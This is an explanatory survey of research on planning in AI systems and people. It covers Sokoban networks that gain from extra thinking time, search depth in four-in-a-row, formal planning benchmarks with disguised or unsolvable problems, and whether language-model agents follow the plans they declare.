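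The waiting test is more specific to planning. Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, but the network kept computing. The success rate rose by about 5% across five trained networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Later studies found the same effect. Bush and colleagues trained a similar network and tested it on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels with zero to five waiting steps. It did better when it waited. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a web page about the project, shows a level that the network normally fails but solves after waiting for three steps. However, the effect can be very small. A version with one layer instead of three solved 0.8% more medium levels after five waiting steps, which on 1,000 levels would be a net gain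 of eight.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six waiting steps raised their network's success rate by 4.7%, but that the rate fell slightly when the network waited for more than 16 steps. The extra time helped more on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only if it waited, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Waiting therefore seems to help partly by preventing a greedy push that would make the level impossible.

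### Pacing before a move

The network also delays some moves when nobody forces it to wait. In some levels, it walks the player in a loop back to the starting square without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *pacing*. Pacing is surprising because each step carries a 0.1-point penalty and a loop makes no progress. The researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

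The researchers suspected that pacing gives the network time to compute. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, they made the player stand still whenever a loop was about to begin, for as many steps as the loop would have lasted. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as it had without the intervention for at least 30 steps. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more these networks stood still, while the total time they spent looping or standing still stayed roughly the same. If most loops were clumsy navigation, standing still would not have replaced them this closely. Some loops probably are accidental, since about a quarter of the early ones remained after the forced wait.

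Pacing could be a habit learned through trial and reward rather than a deliberate choice, just as training made the token valuable to Lind's simulated ravens. Four steps of pacing lose 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so pacing raises the expected score if it increases the network's chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points. The threshold is somewhat higher if later rewards count for less, as they do in training. The loops show that extra computation is useful to the network, but not what the network computes.

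### What else could explain the gain

More time improves many kinds of calculation, including ones that involve no planning. A clerk given ten minutes to add up a column of figures will make fewer mistakes than one given a minute. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that language models could do far more additions in one go if they reasoned first.

The Sokoban network might need thinking time only for information to spread across the board. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so a distant wall takes several rounds of computation to affect what the network does with a nearby box. But the main network runs nine layers of computation per step, enough to carry information across an eight-by-eight board, and a shortcut also spreads a summary of the whole board. The network probably has most of the information before its first move, although it may not yet have computed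 what that information implies when combined.

Waiting may also help because the network starts each level with an empty memory, which would make its early decisions worse whether or not they require foresight. The simpler network that Guez and colleagues tested also starts with an empty memory, and waiting did not help it, but it was a much weaker player. A better control would be to make the network wait at the start of one level and then switch it to another. Most of the gain should remain after the switch if waiting helps only because the memory is no longer empty, but it should disappear if the network uses the time to plan, because the plan was for the wrong level.

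Where the gain from waiting occurs matters more than its size. If waiting improved all decisions equally, it should help about as much on levels where the tempting push is right as on levels where it is fatal. Taufeeque and colleagues found that waiting prevented premature pushes, which fits planning better. But a network that had learned to recognise hopeless positions, and did so more reliably with time, would also avoid those pushes. Researchers could use paired levels, like the paired maps of the ice, that look the same around the first box but need different first pushes because of something further away. If waiting increases the number of pairs in which the network gets both levels right, the network must be using the time to take distant parts of the level into account.

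An agent can also plan without benefiting from a wait. The network with no memory between steps computes everything afresh from the same picture, so waiting cannot help it. Taufeeque and colleagues still found signs inside it of plans that reach many steps ahead. Waiting also won't help a planner that already has enough time. In their main network, most of the gain from waiting appeared early in training, and on medium levels it later shrank slowly. They suggest that the network had become better at judging when to pause. A small gain could therefore mean that an agent plans little or that it already manages its thinking time well.

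If the network plans, it may not plan the way a conventional program would. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the same levels with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps extending the most promising partial solution. The network did not need more waiting steps on the levels where A* had to examine more positions.

### Inferring depth from moves

An agent can use extra time to look further ahead or to consider more options, and the waiting test does not show which. To measure lookahead depth, researchers usually build several artificial players that search to different depths and see which one best predicts the agent's moves.

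*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* applied this method to people collecting gems. The problems came in eight groups, one for each minimum depth of lookahead from one to eight steps. For each group, the artificial player that best matched people's initial choices looked exactly as far ahead as the problems required. People seem to adjust their depth to the problem, so a shallow search on an easy problem does not show how far ahead someone can look.

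Four-in-a-row allows a similar measurement in a competitive game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go in any empty square. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* gives the number of possible unfinished positions as about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, which is too many for anyone to memorise.

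Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, inferred how far ahead people look in this game from their moves alone. They used an artificial player that scores each position on features such as two or three pieces in a row. It repeatedly picks a promising position, adds the moves that could follow, and uses the new scores to update those of the earlier moves. One setting controls how long this search continues, and the researchers adjusted it until the artificial player's choices matched a person's as closely as possible.

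Some moves look weak at first but create two threats a few turns later, when the opponent can block only one. A player who searches five moves deep will often choose such a move, which a player who searches one move deep rarely will. One such choice might be luck, but if a person makes them regularly, the deeper search describes that person better. The journal version of *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that players in the 2023 data, after hours of practice, matched an average of 636 rounds of search, or a depth of about five moves. The estimated depth ranged from about four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and rose with expertise.

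This estimate depends on the scoring rule. An experienced player may recognise a winning pattern of pieces without working through the moves that follow. If the scoring rule leaves that pattern out, the artificial player has to search deeper to find the same move, and the estimate will overstate how far ahead the person looks.

### Search trees in reasoning traces

Language models that reason before answering often write out the moves they are considering, so researchers can read the search instead of inferring it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *The Horizon Gap*, did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They chose the game partly because it is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

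Twenty-seven models played a tournament in which every pair met four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14. Those 14 produced 9,696 full traces in 1,092 games. Developers have since replaced most of the 27 models.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the player explicitly considered. The first level contains the player's possible moves, the second the opponent's replies, and so on. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. The two trees matched exactly in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%.

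Models that wrote larger search trees generally won more often. GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at the higher of two levels of reasoning effort. This is the thinking-time effect again, although a model can also use the extra reasoning to recheck the board.

The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, with a mean of 1.78. So a typical model often considered its own next move without writing down the opponent's reply. Chen and colleagues predicted each model's win rate from its depth and its breadth, the number of first moves it considered. Breadth predicted winning (*p* = 0.0025), but depth did not once they had accounted for breadth (*p* = 0.82).

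This is weak evidence that depth is useless. The analysis covered only 14 models, those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and none searched as deeply on average as practised people do. But it shows how extra thinking time could improve play without deeper lookahead, since a model that considers eight first moves is less likely to miss the best one than a model that considers three.

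### Do models act on what they foresee?

To find out whether the models acted on the moves they wrote down, Chen and colleagues compared two rules for choosing a move from the tree. Both score positions in the same way. The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move for their own side. The *myopic* rule scores only the position straight after each first move.

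Suppose a trace considers two first moves, A and B, and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model.

| First move | Score straight after the move | Scores after the two replies | Value under the myopic rule | Value under the full-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |

The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so A is worth only 1 and B is worth 2. It favours B, while the myopic rule favours A. Neither rule chooses with certainty. If *V* is the value of a move, the probability of choosing A is

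e^*V*(A) / (e^*V*(A) + e^*V*(B)).

The myopic rule therefore chooses A 88% of the time and the full-tree rule 27% of the time. This makes A about 3.3 times as probable under the myopic rule, and B about 6 times as probable under the full-tree rule. A single turn is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over hundreds of turns.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a rule that mixes the two, with a weight of γ on the replies and 1 − γ on the score straight after the move. In the example, A is worth 5 − 4γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the rule switches from A to B when γ rises above two-thirds. The closer a model's fitted γ is to 1, the more the model acts on its deeper lookahead.

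The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. It alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that people's moves fitted a tree search better than a myopic rule.

Because the scoring rule came from research on people, it might have suited shallow choices better than deep ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more general scoring rule. The myopic rule again fitted better for every model, but γ was above zero for three of them, at 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These models may have made some use of the replies they considered.

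A myopic model can still block threats without looking ahead to the opponent's next move. It chooses moves by the score immediately after each one, and that score counts the opponent's rows of two and three. In the terms used earlier, this is a greedy policy with a good immediate score. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

### Cutting passages out of the trace

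Chen and colleagues also tested whether the written lookahead causes the choice of move. For three models, they cut passages out of finished traces, gave the shortened text back as the model's own reasoning, and asked for a move straight away. Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. They then also removed everything about one possible first move, and put parts of it back. The table shows how often the move changed in each model.

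| Text about one first move | When it was the chosen move | When it was a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Passages that mention only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Passages that mention only replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly affects the choice, and almost all of the effect comes from the passages about first moves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but do not act on it. In terms of the three conditions for planning, the models form sequences of future moves, but the later moves have little influence on what the models do.

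The experiment doesn't rule out that deeper lookahead affects the choice of move. Suppose a model works through four moves, finds that it wins, and then writes "so the centre square is clearly best". That sentence mentions only a first move, so the researchers would put it back, and the model could choose the centre square without the analysis. But the deeper lookahead would still have caused the choice, because it led to the verdict. A stricter test would change an opponent's reply in the trace before the model reaches any verdict, then let the model write the rest. If the model acts on its lookahead, it should choose another move when the changed reply makes the centre square a bad choice.

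The first row of the table also shows that the models made the same move in 40% to 68% of turns even when the whole discussion of that move was removed. They may have relied on what they had written about the board, or on computation that never appeared in the text. A model with a written depth of 1 could therefore have considered replies without writing them down.

This makes the comparison with people uncertain. Chen and colleagues point out that they read the language models' search from text, whereas the depth of four to six moves for people comes from a model fitted to people's play. People asked to write down their thoughts might also leave out most of the replies they had imagined. It would be fairer to fit the artificial player of van Opheusden and colleagues to the language models' moves and compare the resulting depths with those for people. That would need no traces, so it could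 include the 13 models that gave only summaries, to which the results for the other 14 may not apply.

Ignoring deep lookahead may also be sensible. If a model updates an imagined board correctly 90% of the time, it gets a sequence of four moves entirely right only 66% of the time, and a choice based on that sequence could be worse than one based on the present position. Chen and colleagues offer this as one explanation. They also suggest that the models may have learned to react to obvious threats instead, or may be unable to carry values back through a long stretch of text.

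Four-in-a-row also differs from the tasks that people give to agents. A game lasts at most 36 moves, an opponent can upset any plan, and players often have to respond to an urgent threat. A programmer planning a week of work faces fewer such surprises and can write an outline and return to it. In the tournament, each request contained only the rules and the current position, so a model had little chance to keep a plan from one turn to the next. A model that chooses moves myopically in this game might still plan over a longer period when the task allows it, and one that looks far ahead in the game might not do so in other tasks.

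### Beginners also search shallowly

Beginners may be a better comparison for the models, because the people who looked four to six moves ahead had practised for hours, while the models had probably seldom seen the game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. They modelled a beginner as a player who looks only one step ahead and prefers moves that help them win or stop the opponent from winning. They compared this model with an "expert" player that searched about five moves deep.

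In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game, looked at the empty board, and estimated how likely a draw was and whether the first player would win. Simulated games between one-step players explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates across the games, close to the maximum of 82% set by how consistent the estimates were. Games between expert players explained 65%, and games between random players explained 47%. People in this experiment were judging games rather than choosing moves, but Collins and colleagues report that the one-step player also generally captured how beginners chose their moves.

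People can plan, but they normally search shallowly in an unfamiliar game. Shallow search also takes less computation, since the one-step player examined about 1/500 as many positions as the expert. The models in the tournament choose moves like beginners, although some of their traces look more like an expert's. Chen and colleagues suggest that people avoid lookahead they will not use because it takes effort, whereas little in a language model's training discourages it from writing such lookahead down.

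People search deeper as they gain experience, and researchers could check whether language models do too. They could let a model play several hundred games under new rules, keeping notes between games, and periodically estimate its search depth from its moves. If the depth rises from one move to four or five, the model searched shallowly at first because it was inexperienced. If the model wins more often but its depth stays at one move, it has probably learned to recognise good positions.

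## Unfamiliar problems, unsolvable problems and declared plans

A model that has seen a problem before can answer it from memory, without planning. Formal planning problems help rule this out, because software can generate any number of new ones and check every answer. Researchers can also replace the names in a familiar problem with unfamiliar ones, or change the problem so it has no solution.

### How software checks a plan

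A formal planning problem consists of an initial state (the facts that are true at the start), a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and a set of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in a language called PDDL.

Suppose *s* is the set of facts that are true now. If action *a* adds the facts add(*a*) and removes the facts del(*a*), the new set is

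*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A checker applies this formula to each action in turn. If any of an action's preconditions is false at that point, the checker rejects the plan and reports the step and the unmet precondition. If it reaches the end and every fact in the goal is true, it accepts the plan. It accepts any plan that works, because it does not compare the plan with a reference plan.

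The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has six steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
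| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, C is not clear, hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, hand is empty |

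If an agent left out step 2, the checker would reject the plan at "pick up B", because the hand would still be holding C.

A greedy policy can go wrong on this problem. Putting B on C straight away achieves half the goal in two moves, but it leaves A at the bottom of the pile, so the agent has to take B off again. Putting A on B as soon as A is clear also achieves half the goal, but B then can't move onto C.

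An agent can avoid the trap without looking ahead by following a simple rule: take every stack apart, then build the goal from the bottom up. This rule solves every Blocksworld problem, and here it produces exactly the six steps in the table. Unnecessary moves on other problems can reveal that an agent is using it. In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first moved the red block down to the table, although that block could have stayed where it was. The checker accepted the plan, even though it took six steps instead of four.

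### The same problem in disguise

Researchers can disguise a problem by renaming everything in it. If they call the blocks k7, p2 and w9, and the four actions "fex", "gul", "tarn" and "osk", the plan in the table becomes "fex w9 k7, gul w9, tarn p2, osk p2 w9, tarn k7, osk k7 p2". They rename the facts too, so the description no longer mentions blocks, hands or tables. A conventional planning program does the same work as before, because it uses only the preconditions and effects. A model that relies on memorised solutions to block-stacking puzzles, or on knowledge of real blocks, should do worse.

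PlanBench, the benchmark that made this test well known, includes disguised versions of Blocksworld and of a delivery problem with trucks and planes. On 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 34.3% of the time and an older model, InstructGPT-3, did so 6.8% of the time. Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of these problems, but that no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised versions.

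Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues took such results as evidence that language models do not plan unaided. In their view, ordinary models produce answers by "approximate retrieval" of what they have seen, which cannot solve planning problems reliably. They recommend having a model propose plans and a separate program check them, so that the combined system outputs only plans that work.

Valmeekam and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, might be a different kind of system. The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They then made a new disguise from random strings, in case the published one had leaked into the training data, and the score fell to 37.3%. On undisguised problems with six to 20 blocks, the model solved 23.6%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the smaller problems in about a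 quarter of a second each.

### Frontier models against conventional planners

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on much harder problems and added Gemini 3.1 Pro in a 2026 revision. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

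| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The broad claim that language models cannot solve planning problems without help is therefore out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many problems as the best planner, and only 14 fewer with random names than with the original ones. Since the problems were new, it could not have memorised their solutions.

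However, Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's reasoning traces that it consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest. If its success on disguised problems depended on recognising a familiar puzzle, the drop should have been larger on the domains it did not recognise.

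This result makes recall an unlikely explanation, but the model could still be using general routines instead of looking ahead. Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by taking every stack apart first. The models also did best in domains where the same few actions repeat, such as making sandwiches for a group of children. In Miconic, another domain, a lift that has to take passengers to their floors can always succeed by fetching and delivering them one at a time.

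That routine could explain the longest plan any model produced, a Miconic plan of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. The routine takes about four actions per passenger, so a plan of that length would serve about 430 passengers, and the largest problems had 470. Sokoban is a better test of lookahead because a bad push can make the problem unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

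### What a disguise leaves open

A disguised problem is harder to read as well as harder to recognise. The model has to keep track of what names such as "fex" and "tarn" mean while it works, so a lower score might reflect the extra reading and memory load. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces on disguised problems and sometimes reached its output limit, which suggests the names alone added a lot of work.

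Valmeekam and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 by including a translation of the disguised terms in the prompt. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about a third when they were written in ordinary terms. So not understanding the terms probably doesn't explain most of its failures, although it still had to apply the translation while solving each problem.

A more direct control would test comprehension separately from planning. PlanBench already includes questions in which the model must predict the result of a list of actions from a given state. If a model answers these correctly with disguised names but cannot find plans, the names are not the main obstacle. GPT-4 answered only 31.8% of them correctly with ordinary names, so it may have failed to plan partly because it could not predict what its actions would do.

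Renaming also leaves the logic of a problem unchanged, so a routine that solves the original solves the disguised version too. Researchers can test for lookahead by changing the rules instead. For example, they could limit how many stacks fit on the table, so that taking everything apart is no longer possible. This resembles blocking the usual route in a detour test.

An agent that can run code could describe the problem in a short program and let a standard search algorithm find the plan. The agent and the program together would then meet all three conditions for planning, because the program compares sequences of actions by their results and the agent acts on the best one. But the model itself would only have recognised that a search would help and described the problem correctly. It may also have memorised the algorithm, so its own lookahead could be as limited as that of a model following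 a supplied strategy for the Tower of Hanoi.

Whether this counts as planning depends on why someone is asking. A regulator assessing what a deployed system can do should count the program as part of the system, but a researcher testing whether the network looks ahead should withhold the tool, as Corrêa and colleagues did.

### Recognising that no plan exists

An agent can show that a problem is solvable with one working plan, which it may have remembered or found by luck, but to show that a problem is unsolvable it has to rule out every possible plan. It can do this by checking every situation it could reach or by finding a general reason why none of them meets the goal. A reactive policy does neither and has an action for every situation, so it would keep moving blocks.

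The three-block problem becomes unsolvable if the table has room for only two stacks. C starts on A, with B beside them, so the table is full. The agent can move C between A and B, or put the block that isn't under C on top of it. But it can lift C only when A and B are both on the table, which leaves no room there for C, and C has to be at the bottom of the finished tower. The agent can reach only seven states, including those in which it is holding a block, and none of them satisfies the goal.

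An agent that follows the rule "take every stack apart" would fail at the second step, when it tried to put C down. An agent that works through the consequences can tell before its first move that the problem is unsolvable. Some unsolvable problems can be recognised without considering any actions. For example, the goal of having A on B, B on C and C on A is contradictory.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that they had made unsolvable by adding an impossible requirement to the goal. The model correctly identified 27% as unsolvable, produced a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. It never called a solvable problem impossible. When the problems used random names, it recognised 16% of the unsolvable ones but also wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable ones. It was therefore only 1.4 times as likely to call an unsolvable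 problem impossible as a solvable one, so that answer was weak evidence that a problem was unsolvable.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test. The researchers wrote 50 problems in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable, and checked the answers against a hidden formal version of each problem. The problems covered five domains, including two new ones about assigning patients to hospital beds and internet traffic to servers. Most of the unsolvable problems differed only slightly from solvable ones. In one delivery problem, for example, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city.

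The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They chose these old models, which do not reason at length before answering, because the prompting methods they wanted to evaluate were designed for such models. They tried six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three kinds of agent that acted step by step. They told every system how to declare a problem unsolvable.

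The systems recognised an unsolvable problem in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly rejected a solvable one once in 1,440 attempts. Their declarations that a problem was unsolvable were therefore very reliable but rare.

Even the correct declarations provide limited evidence of foresight. When the systems produced complete plans, 13 of their 22 correct declarations came from a single problem, in which a robot could never pick up a ball because neither of its grippers was free. An agent can see that by checking what it can do now, without looking ahead. The failures are ambiguous too, because training may have taught the models to attempt an answer to every request, even when they had worked out that the problem was unsolvable.

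A stricter test would use pairs of problems that differ in one fact that matters only late in the plan, such as whether the destination city has a truck. The agent would have to solve one, reject the other and identify the missing truck. An agent that rejected problems at random could not do this reliably. Reasoning models may do much better than the four older models, so researchers should repeat the test on them before drawing conclusions about current agents.

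### Looking before acting

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also separated *sensing*, which gives an agent information without changing the state of the problem, from *acting*, which changes that state. An agent could ask to see the current state, the list of objects or the rules for each action. If it attempted an action whose preconditions were not met, the run ended immediately.

This arrangement should be no harder than writing a complete plan in advance. Four queries reveal everything in the original description, and the agent has enough turns to make them, work out a plan as before and carry it out. If the same model does worse as an agent, the problem itself is not the reason.

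All four models did worse as agents. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable problems with its best prompting method, but only 40% as an agent. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of runs on solvable problems ended with an impossible action. Using a second model call to review each action did not raise the success rate, but this reviewer could not check the state.

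The lack of checking does not itself show a lack of planning, because nothing in these problems changes unless the agent acts. A careful planner could read the description once and keep track of everything from there. The fall from 77.5% to 40% is stronger evidence that the agents did not plan fully. An agent that made a full plan before acting should have matched the higher figure, so these agents probably started acting before they had worked out where their actions would lead. The format of the tool calls may also have made the problem harder for the models to follow.

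Sensing could provide more specific evidence of planning if its timing mattered. Suppose an agent can check whether a door is locked only from the first room, at least ten steps before it could go through the door. An agent that plans its route should check the door before leaving the room only if its route uses that door. An agent with a general habit of checking would check it either way.

### Constraints on the whole plan

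In many everyday tasks, each choice is easy but the choices have to fit together. Suppose a shopper needs shoes and a jacket, and a coupon takes 200 yuan off orders of at least 1,000. The cheapest shoes cost 400 yuan and the cheapest jacket 560, for a total of 960. A jacket for 610 brings the total to 1,010, or 810 after the discount. A shopper who buys the cheapest version of each item therefore pays 150 yuan more than necessary.

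*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from problems like this, with 120 shopping tasks and 120 travel tasks. In the travel tasks, an agent must search a database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then write a minute-by-minute timetable for the whole trip. The trip must stay within budget, leave enough time to get between places and fit opening hours. Software checks the finished plan.

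When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest average score. It produced a completely correct plan in 35.0% of the travel tasks and a completely correct basket in 54.2% of the shopping tasks. Developers have since released stronger models.

Occasional unrelated mistakes would produce a similarly low travel score, so the score doesn't necessarily show that the model could not plan a whole trip. GPT-5.2 satisfied an average of 88.5% of eight general requirements, such as realistic timing and correct costs, and met all the traveller's own requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If failures on these requirements were independent, it would get everything right in 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31%, of tasks, which is slightly below the actual figure.

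An analysis of individual errors gives better evidence of trouble with the whole plan. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the most common errors were in fitting choices together, such as scheduling overlapping activities or combining items and coupons poorly. Models also did worse on longer trips, but these require more searching and leave more room for ordinary slips.

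Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only the coupon. It would apply to orders over 1,000 yuan in one version of a task and over 2,000 yuan in the other. The agent would see the same products and do the same searches, but the best jacket would be different. An agent that considers the whole basket should change its choice, while one that judges each item separately should buy the same jacket both times.

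### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

Language-model agents often write a plan before they start work. That plan is evidence of planning only if it influences what the agent does. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues examined this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were doing household chores in a text game, using websites and repairing software.

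Each model first declared one of four ways of planning:

- *Predefined*: write the full plan and follow it without changes.
- *Sequential*: carry out one step at a time and revise the rest as needed.
- *Hierarchical*: divide the task into smaller goals.
- *Search*: try several plans and choose the best result.

The model then wrote its plan, and the researchers put it in the prompt of an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time. The agent did not have to follow the plan. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

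The agents usually did not follow the declared plan. Depending on the model, they carried out its steps in order in 22% to 27% of household runs and 12% to 25% of software repairs. On the two website benchmarks, they did so in 28% to 45% of Mind2Web runs and 42% to 68% of WebArena runs. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4, including its success rates with and without a plan.

| Tasks | Kept declared steps in order | Success without a written plan | Success with the plan in the prompt | Success when software enforced the most successful single way of planning on every task |
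|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% |

Adding a written plan made little difference to success rates. Across all three models and four sets of tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Either the agents made little use of their plans, or the plans mostly contained steps they would have taken anyway.

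Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans, partly because longer plans have more steps to skip. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps. If its chance of departing from the plan were the same at every step, it would keep to about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the actual 21%. Gemma-4's rate fell from 50% to 5%, well below the 36% expected from a constant chance, so it seems to have had particular trouble with longer plans.

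All these percentages are approximate. The researchers had the program and two people judge whether the agent had followed its plan in 100 runs, then measured how well their judgements agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who often disagreed with each other too and scored only 0.35.

Departing from a plan can also be a sign of good planning. If an agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard but sees one on the table, it should skip the cupboard. The program would count that as a failure to follow the plan, just as it would if the agent had forgotten the step. An agent's actions may also match its plan without being guided by it. An agent heating an egg has to find it, pick it up and put it in the microwave in that order, whether or not it declared a plan.

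Oota and colleagues also used software to enforce whichever way of planning the model had declared. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48.0% to 72.1% on the household tasks and from 36.0% to 41.5% on software repairs, but changed little on the websites. It was higher still when the software used the most successful single way of planning for every task, whatever the model had declared (last column of the table). In both cases the software makes the agent follow the structure, so the gains are not evidence that the model would stick to its plan on its own. The search method also tries out several plans and keeps the best result, so it relies partly on trial and error. It still beat three ordinary attempts judged in the same way by 12 to 38 percentage points on the household tasks, so extra attempts do not explain the whole gain.

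The content of the declarations was not very informative either. The models matched ways of planning to tasks no better than a random shuffle of their choices would have. On the household tasks, a language model's rating of a plan's quality barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (at most 0.18). A sensible written plan is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will act.

Researchers could test whether an agent uses its plan by replacing the plan before the agent starts. Suppose an agent has to collect a mug and a plate, and its plan puts the mug first. Researchers could give one copy of the agent that plan and another copy a plan that puts the plate first. If both copies fetch the mug first, the plan is not determining the order. If each copy follows the plan it received, the plan does influence its actions, but an agent that obeys any list it is given would pass too. Adding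 a step that would ruin the task can help distinguish such an agent from one that evaluates its plan, which should leave that step out.

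## Checking behaviour against what happens inside the model

Swapping an agent's written plan or moving an obstacle can rule out particular alternatives to planning, but according to an old argument, no behaviour could rule out all of them. For any planner, one can imagine a huge table listing what it would do in every situation. An agent that looked up each action in the table would behave exactly like the planner without considering any consequences.

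In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is finite because people can type only so many words in that time. At each turn, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would answer any question sensibly, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He extends the argument to a robot, whose senses could deliver only a finite number of patterns in a given time.

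Block also describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but once we know his method, we can't infer anything about his intelligence from them.

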